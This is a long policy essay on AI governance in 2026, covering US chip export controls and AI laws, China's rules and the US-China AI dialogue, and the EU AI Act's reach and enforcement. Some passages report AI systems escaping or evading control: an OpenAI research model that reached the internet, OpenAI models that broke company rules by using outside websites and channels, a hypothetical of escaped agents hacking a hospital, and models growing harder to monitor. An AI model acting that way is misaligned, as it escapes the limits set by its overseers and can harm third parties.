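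But none of those chips had shipped by May. In July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Chinese government was restricting imports too, because it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. It let in the first H200s only in August and made buyers keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November around 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

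Washington can therefore deny chips to China by itself, but it needs Beijing's agreement to supply them. This weakens one of the main arguments for selling, that American chips would keep China from relying on its own. It also makes the effect of the 2025 decision hard to judge, since we don't know how many H200s China would have bought if both governments had allowed it.

BIS then tightened the policy on November 16 with a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to around 760 H200 chips at their published speed. The day after the rule came out, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth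 of them in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

By then Huang had resigned over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied trying to spy on him, and Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days, under pressure from Trump. In early December leaders of both parties agreed to attach three chip bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes the three bills in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of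 the machines that make chips.

### A government project

Some people think the US government will eventually do much more than regulate AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build superintelligence. He argued that no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies, and that the government would not leave something so important to its military power in private hands. He thought the companies might work for the government through contracts or a joint venture, much as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon, and didn't expect it to seize them outright.

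Aschenbrenner expected the government to wake up to AI once it became frightening enough, even though some people saw no sign of this in Washington. He pointed to the response to Covid. In February 2020 the government was doing little, and within weeks Congress was spending trillions of dollars.

By December 2026 the government had not taken over frontier development. Companies still owned the leading models and decided when to train them. In June Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers, and American intelligence agencies now screen some models before release if the developer agrees, according to the public affairs broadcaster TVW. A voluntary White House accord and a new "Super Intelligence Force" followed in the autumn. These steps fit Aschenbrenner's view that the state would take more interest, but they fall far short of a joint project. His deadline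 hasn't passed, so the prediction may still come true. If it does, the companies that people spent these years influencing may no longer be making the decisions.

### Who decides in the United States

The US government is made up of many actors who often want different things. The White House can move fastest. The president signs executive orders, and the Office of Management and Budget makes sure agencies carry out his policies. The Center for American Progress's *The White House Chapter* lists several other White House offices with a say in AI, including the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. But the agencies decide most of the details. An official at BIS who decides how much remote computing power needs a licence can affect more chips than many members of Congress will.

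The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This gives the new majority a reason to act, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support them. To override a veto with every member voting, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

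Londono (2026) welcomes this in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Trump prefers light regulation, so a bill has to be modest to survive. Jones Walker notes that Congress can also act without passing a major AI law. Its committees can demand documents and question executives under oath. It can refuse to fund lawsuits against state AI laws, and it can pay for more technical staff at the government's AI standards centre. The Senate can reject the president's nominees to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

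Courts can block any of these actors. A company that receives an order under the Defense Production Act could comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which judges can sometimes do within days. Outsiders can rarely do much to influence a judge beyond bringing a good case or filing a useful brief.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

With no federal law on frontier AI, states have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model they release. They must report critical safety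 incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers and covers some risks from models that a company uses only internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Developers sell the same models across the country, so a safety plan published under California's law informs people in every state. But a disclosure law can't constrain companies the way an export ban does, because a company may comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

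The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Congress considered a moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. The same month, the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), under which agencies may limit AI funding to states whose rules would hinder the funding's purpose. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC proposed a policy in July 2026 under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

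The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel a state's law, and the White House has asked Congress for a national standard. But a lawsuit can have an effect before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The state had already been debating that law for some time, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

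Congress is now debating how much state AI law a federal law should replace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan House draft that would have overridden certain state laws for three years. The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the elections, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, began rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

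*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both sides of this dispute. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, wants one national standard because conflicting rules are expensive, especially for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but says three years is "a lifetime in AI". Schruers has a point about cost, although the heaviest duties in California's law fall on companies that can easily afford them. For frontier safety, the strength of the law matters more than which government writes it. A strong federal law would be better than three state ones, but a weak one that overrode them could leave the country with less protection than it has now.

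### Is Washington too weak or too unwilling?

Many people who accept that the US government is powerful still don't expect it to do much. In late September 2026, when industry leaders were asking for regulation, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that neither Congress nor Trump was likely to act on the gravest risks. The only measure Congress might plausibly have passed before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Polyakova doubts that better politics would help. She argues that legislators aren't technologists and can't foresee what AI will be able to do, so their rules are almost out of date by the time they pass. She suspects that the rules companies build into AI systems will matter more.

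Her argument works best against laws that list particular uses or capabilities. It is weaker against a duty to test each new model and report what goes wrong, since the tests can change as the models do. BIS can update export rules even more easily, because it doesn't have to wait for Congress.

That flexibility also makes executive actions easy to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duties under the Defense Production Act. Biden's administration also issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, with controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. Trump's officials declined to enforce it and formally abolished it in November 2026, so anyone who had spent a year helping to design it had little lasting effect on policy. A statute is harder to pass but also harder to undo, which is a good reason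 to care about the defence bill even if its chip provisions are narrower than an executive rule could be.

People who think the US government matters most reply that it makes a decision even when it refuses to act. If it passes no law on testing, each company decides how much testing is enough. If it allows a chip to be sold, it changes what rival countries can build. The Senate's 2025 vote against the moratorium created no new rules, but it kept states free to enforce theirs. This reply is right about the government's power, but by itself it gives nobody a reason to try to influence the government, because a refusal can have enormous effects and still be impossible to change.

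The chip dispute is better evidence that people can change US government policy. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got Congress to remove from the defence package a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. A year later congressional leaders accepted three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment over the industry's objections. Few outsiders have Huang's access to a president, and nobody could have planned the scandal that followed. But supporters of tighter controls had been working on the three bills for months, so they had the text ready when Congress became willing to pass it.

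## The view that China has to be influenced as well

Some people think that influencing Washington isn't enough, because Congress can bind every American developer but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. China is the only other country with several companies training models near the frontier. People who hold this view have two main arguments, one of which would hold even if Chinese companies never caught up.

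They argue first that limiting only American companies may fail. Suppose Congress orders a one-year pause because the newest models have become dangerous, and Chinese developers are seven months behind. If they keep up their pace, they reach the same dangerous level seven months into the pause. The pause has then delayed the danger by seven months instead of twelve, and Chinese companies lead for the other five. The last step in Amodei's plan for slowing down is also an agreement with authoritarian governments.

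The example assumes that Chinese developers would go just as fast with nobody ahead of them, but they might slow down, because following is easier than leading. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which could help them train their own models. Nobody knows how much Chinese developers would slow down without new American models to learn from, but if they went half as fast, they would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap, and a one-year pause would end before they closed it.

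The second argument is that Chinese decisions affect American AI, even while Chinese models stay behind, because they can change what Americans believe about China. President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, as Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An official who thinks this way will resist any safety rule that slows American companies down, and an executive can use the same reasoning to justify a rushed release. If Beijing made its companies test new models for the ability to help build biological weapons, and let foreigners check the results, American opponents of such tests would find it harder to argue that testing gives China an advantage.

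But Americans might race anyway, because the leading American companies already have each other to fear. Some of them may talk about China mainly because it gives them a respectable reason to avoid regulation. Trump's behaviour is some evidence that competition with China does matter. He had long insisted that regulation would help China lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but on November 20 he announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He may have found limits more acceptable once they would apply to both countries. But he was also under pressure from growing tech outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

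### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap differ a good deal, partly because some researchers compare countries while others compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones that stay on the developer's servers. The table includes figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

| Estimate | Models compared | Method | Gap |
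|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models and best models overall | An index that combines many benchmarks into one score | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models | The same index | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | Outside estimates cited in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* | 4 to 8 months |
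| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models | Ratings from people who vote between two anonymous answers | 2.7% |

Epoch AI's two figures both measure how long trailing models take to match a leading model's score, but they cover different groups of models. The open-weight figure includes American models such as Meta's Llama, and the Chinese figure includes models that Chinese companies keep closed. The groups overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models in 2025 were Chinese.

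Stanford HAI's small gap of 2.7% is compatible with a lag of seven months. The voting site rates models much as chess federations rate players. On a rating of about 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is roughly 40 points, so the higher-rated model would win about 56% of the votes between the two. The percentage means little, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink it without changing any votes. Voters also tend to ask everyday questions, which two models may answer almost equally well even if only one can finish a long programming job.

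For judging danger, hacking ability matters more than popularity. The UK institute gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest ones they can complete. In its December 2025 report, this length was doubling about every eight months. If open-weight models were also four to eight months behind at hacking, the longest tasks they could complete would be about 50% to 70% as long as those the best closed models could. This figure is rough because the outside estimates of the gap don't measure hacking specifically. If progress has since sped up, the same lag would mean a larger gap in ability.

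All of these estimates predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing Astra internally. They also compare released models, so American companies that hold back their strongest models will look closer to their Chinese rivals than they are.

### When a company publishes its weights

DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor everyone who runs a copy, cut off a dangerous user or fix the copies people already have. Beijing can still punish the developer, but it can't recall those copies either. Users can also retrain the model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. Someone could use similar methods to remove a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks.

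Open-weight releases also limit what American companies can achieve by being careful. If OpenAI gives a powerful hacking model only to people who defend computer systems, they have to find and fix the weaknesses in those systems before a comparable open-weight model appears. They can do much more in eight months than in three. OpenAI can't give them more time by itself, because other companies and their governments decide whether to publish such a model. Some of those companies are American, so persuading the Chinese ones wouldn't be enough. A criminal with a copy of a very large model would still need expensive chips to run thousands of agents, which gives some protection.

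### Who decides in China

Communist Party leaders set the direction of China's AI policy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's two dozen top officials, and called for systems to give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns such priorities into plans and divides the work among ministries. In August 2025 it published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The leadership therefore wants AI to be both safe and widely used, and officials below it have to decide what to do when these goals conflict.

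The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces most of the rules for AI services that the public uses. It is both a state regulator and the office of a Party commission on the internet. Its main job has always been to control online information, and its AI rules reflect this.

Chinese companies decide what to train and usually whether to publish it. They are much less able to defy their government than Anthropic was when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but they can influence the rules. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes how Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for the technology behind deepfakes, and regulators adopted the term. Sheehan also describes how a magazine's investigation of delivery apps that gave drivers impossible deadlines helped put protections for workers into China's rules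 on algorithms.

Research institutes supply many of the technical ideas. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It proposes thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Companies don't have to follow it, but a regulator could use the Chinese text as a first draft of binding thresholds.

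### What Chinese law requires

China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022, on synthetic media since January 2023 and on generative AI since August 2023. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Under the generative AI rules, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must use lawful training data and keep the answers in line with "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also register its algorithm and go through a security assessment. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should prepare large sets of test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

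These rules do little about loss of control. They mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A developer could use a dangerous model internally to speed up its research, and the rules wouldn't apply. California's law, by contrast, covers some risks from internal use.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025, mentions loss of control and help with weapons, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but doesn't give frontier developers detailed duties. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025.

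Still, China requires a check on public AI services before launch, which the United States does not. Regulators could add tests for dangerous abilities to that check much more easily than they could build a new system. An outsider who wants such tests may find it more realistic to try to influence a technical committee that writes the details than the Politburo.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed under Trump with his visit to Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on governing AI.

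Specialists disagreed about how much the Trump-Xi summit had achieved. The think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and thought the summit had brought AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two countries.

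The first session took place during trade talks in New York on September 20, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the two delegations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one line at the end of a report on trade. The commerce ministry later said the two men would run the AI dialogue as part of their economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors who meet often, but it also makes people who mainly negotiate tariffs responsible for AI safety, and a trade dispute could easily interrupt the dialogue.

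Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the year's main written commitments. Both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November. Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House didn't define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be useful in a crisis. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone in Washington could explain quickly.

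The two governments described the agreement in different words. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua called the technology artificial intelligence throughout *Urgent* (2026).

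The two governments also disagree about what the talks should lead to. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. On the day of that report, a Chinese spokesman called for a global system centred on the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* says Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead. If he believes that, he has a reason to distrust any Chinese proposal to slow down, even a sincere one.

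Bessent described more ambitious aims in a speech on November 10, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

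Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the American state broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Xinhua's account, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, which is a much broader point.

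| Understanding | Form | Details still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September | Agenda and goals |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September | Definition of an incident, duty to report |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expectation in Bessent's speech, November 10 | Which methods, and who would share them |
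| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November 20 | Agreed text, scope, any means of checking |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks to the press, November 20 | Content, timetable, how they would apply |

The scope of the military understanding is especially unclear. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of major operations. A rule that covered only major operations would leave out many smaller uses of force. Human involvement can also mean very little, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve a target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions humans must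 make.

These understandings are evidence that the two governments will talk about AI, which many people doubted, and that a few officials such as Bessent have a large say in what the talks cover. The understandings don't limit what AI systems either country may train. There may be no written definition of an incident yet, in which case an outsider with a good one could propose it.

### Chips, money and access

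Some people accept all this and still think China should be a low priority. Its developers have much less private capital than American ones and can't freely buy the best chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If compute determines who builds transformative AI first, Americans will make the decisive choices, and trying to influence Beijing takes time away from influencing Washington.

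This is a good reply to anyone who expects China to win the race, but the first argument for influencing China doesn't require China to win. A Chinese company that releases an open-weight model seven months late can still undo a careful American decision. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite several years of chip restrictions. The chip shortage should hurt them more if progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of agents, because even a copied model needs chips to run. The second argument holds even if China is weak, as long as American politicians fear it.

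Access is a harder problem, because foreigners can't lobby the Politburo and Chinese citizens can't campaign against government policy as Americans can. A law in force since 2017 requires foreign non-governmental organisations to have an official Chinese sponsor and register with the police to open an office. Americans with close Chinese contacts may also face more suspicion at home after the Huang affair. So even if China is one of the most important actors, it could be a poor choice for most people who want to influence AI.

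People who organise exchanges between experts reply that they don't need to lobby anyone. Chinese officials already ask their own scientists for advice, so foreign researchers can reach the government by discussing technical questions with those scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, works this way. In March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons eight months later, but nobody has shown that the scientists influenced it. Sheehan's examples are better evidence that ideas from outside the government can change Chinese rules, although the people in those examples were Chinese.

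Translators have the more modest aim of stopping each side from acting on a false picture of the other. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, publishes English versions of Chinese technology policies and asks specialists to explain them. This work is hard partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who calls for AI *anquan* could be talking about preventing accidents, protecting state secrets or censoring a chatbot. An American who reads only "security" may wrongly see a rival preparing for conflict, while one who reads only "safety" may wrongly see a partner. Good translation can correct both mistakes, and it doesn't require permission from Beijing. But if it shows that Chinese leaders really are racing, it could make American officials less willing to slow down.

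## The view that the European Union matters through its market

None of the leading frontier developers is based in the European Union, and the EU can't stop Nvidia from selling chips to anyone. But the EU has about 450 million people and many wealthy businesses, and AI companies want to sell to them. People who think the EU matters argue that this lets European officials affect how companies build AI in California, and perhaps in China too.

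The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this influence the *Brussels Effect* in 2012. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply an EU rule outside the EU because running one product is easier than running two. It is *de jure* when other governments copy the rule into their own law. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had both effects after 2018. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American visitors two of the GDPR's rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, so even the best-known example of the effect was far from complete. The paper also counts six countries that had adopted similar rules, including Japan and Argentina.

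If AI rules spread the same way, someone who improves a clause in EU law could change the models that people use in Brazil, but a badly written clause would spread too.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Much of it concerns uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring or medical devices. Its separate duties for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task, affect frontier developers more. Every provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

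The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

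A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model's risks. By August 2025 the signatories of the whole code included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer signed. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act. It still has to obey the Act but must show in some other way that it does.

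Four of the five leading frontier developers accepted the safety chapter. This is weaker evidence of European influence than it looks, because most of them already had their own safety policies. The code probably changed what they must report to a regulator more than what they test.

### Bradford's five conditions

Siegmann and Anderljung adapted five conditions for a de facto effect from Bradford's work. They studied the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no special duties for general-purpose models, so testing the conditions on frontier AI goes somewhat beyond their study.

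For EU rules to spread abroad, the European market has to be large and the companies that serve it have to sell elsewhere too. EU rules on chemicals spread widely because chemical companies trade all over the world, while rules on metals didn't, because most metal companies sell close to home. Frontier developers are more like the chemical companies. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, after three rough methods gave 15%, 20% and 22%. The small number of leading developers also helps, because each sells enough in Europe to cover the fixed costs of complying, and a small group can more easily settle on the same approach.

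European rules must also be stricter in some respect than other countries' rules to change what companies do there. They are easily stricter than American federal law, which requires very little. The AI Act adds most where it goes further than California's law, above all by letting a regulator demand changes to a model.

Bradford's condition of *regulatory capacity* requires the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. In 2022 there were good reasons to doubt that the EU had either. The draft Act required training data to be "free of errors", which is close to impossible. Ireland's data protection authority, which oversees many American technology companies, had left 98% of the major cases referred to it unresolved, according to a 2021 report by an Irish civil liberties group. The final Act avoids such delays by national authorities for general-purpose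 models by putting the AI Office in charge of them instead.

Demand has to be *inelastic*, meaning that customers don't leave when a rule raises the price or removes a feature. European consumers won't move abroad to avoid a rule about chatbots. Customers outside Europe can switch to a rival more easily, so a developer may not want to annoy them with a safeguard that only European law requires. The developer is less likely to lose them if its main rivals all sell in Europe and have to follow the same rule.

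The last condition is that making two versions costs more than making one. In simplified form, a company that stays in the EU will sell its compliant version everywhere if

R<sub>c</sub> − V<sub>c</sub> > R<sub>n</sub> − V<sub>n</sub> − D

Here R<sub>c</sub> is the company's revenue outside Europe from the compliant version, and V<sub>c</sub> is the running cost of complying there. R<sub>n</sub> and V<sub>n</sub> are the same quantities for a version that ignores EU rules, and D is the extra cost of building and maintaining a second version. Suppose a safeguard would lose the company $400 million in sales outside Europe and cost nothing to run. The company will include the safeguard only in Europe if a second version costs $300 million, but will include it everywhere if a second version costs $500 million.

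EU rules about testing, security and training data are more likely to affect frontier AI in the rest of the world than rules about what a chatbot may say. A company can't protect its model's weights only from thieves in Europe. If a test in Paris shows that a model can help design a pathogen, the company also knows this about the same model sold in Texas. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term *early forking* for cases where a company would have to split a system in two at an early stage of development. They expect rules that would force an early fork to spread beyond the EU, because keeping two versions would mean paying twice for the most expensive work. But a company can easily add a label or a refusal filter only for European users.

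### Ways around the European rules

A developer that doesn't want to build a separate model for Europe can release the same one there later. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that some developers would do this, and some soon did, for reasons that had little to do with the AI Act. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

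An EU safety rule has less effect on other countries when a company releases its model later in Europe than elsewhere. If Americans get a new model four months before Europeans do, EU law may do nothing to prevent harm during those months. The company may still test more carefully from the start, because changing a finished model to enter Europe could be expensive.

Internal use is a bigger gap. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as they aren't essential to a service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use its best model to speed up its research for a year and have few or no obligations to the AI Office. Once the company sells the model, it must also assess risks that arise during development, but by then it may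 already have used the model to build a successor. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the exemption for development makes it unclear how far the Commission could insist on this.

The research model that reached the internet from inside OpenAI in September 2026 shows why the gap matters. If the greatest dangers come from unreleased models, a law based on market access will often apply too late.

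### Copying by other governments

The de jure effect could fill some of these gaps, because a government that copies EU rules can enforce them at home. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways this can happen:

- A government adopts the rules because it thinks they are good.
- The EU promotes them in international negotiations and standards bodies.
- Companies that already follow them lobby for the same rules elsewhere, so that local rivals have to follow them too.
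- The EU makes them a condition of trade.

They expected smaller trading partners to copy the EU more than the United States would, and thought some American states might copy it too. Colorado passed an AI law, since weakened, that put its main duties on high-risk uses, as the AI Act does. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses. These similarities don't prove copying, since governments with the same problem may reach similar answers independently.

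The EU is still trying diplomacy. In November 2026 it renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping that Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make a deal easier, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is raising the pact in the G7, the G20 and the UN.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had no power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models during their first year. It gained that power on August 2, 2026. A month earlier, the EU had agreed to a package of amendments, called the AI Omnibus, that delayed other parts of the Act.

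| Date | Part of the AI Act that takes effect |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; duty to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, added by the Omnibus |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, delayed by 16 months |
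| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, delayed by 12 months |

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, impose fines and require companies to reduce risks. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The European Commission began using its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act by requesting information from AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One covered safety, security and outside testing, and went to developers that included some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29 and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI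 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24 and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", so it's unclear whether a company could have ignored them without penalty.

After the incidents of the summer, the Commission asked more specifically about OpenAI models that had broken the company's own rules by using websites and communication channels, including the developer platform RubyGems. A spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself, which would make it less dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

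By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of early December 2026, no fine, recall or other order against a general-purpose model under the Act was publicly known.

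Four months is too short to call this a failure, since competition cases often take years, but AI models change much faster than that. Three European policy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking for the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that companies report, because the strictest duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

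### What a fine is worth

The largest fine for breaking the general-purpose rules is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In August 2026 Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue just above $65 billion, and 3% of $65 billion is $1.95 billion. That revenue figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a whole year. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum fine for a company growing as quickly as Anthropic would be much smaller.

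Suppose the company makes 15% of its sales in the EU. This figure comes from the low estimate for the whole AI market in 2021 and 2022, rather than from any developer's accounts. At that share, leaving the EU would cost the company $9.75 billion in sales a year, five times the maximum fine.

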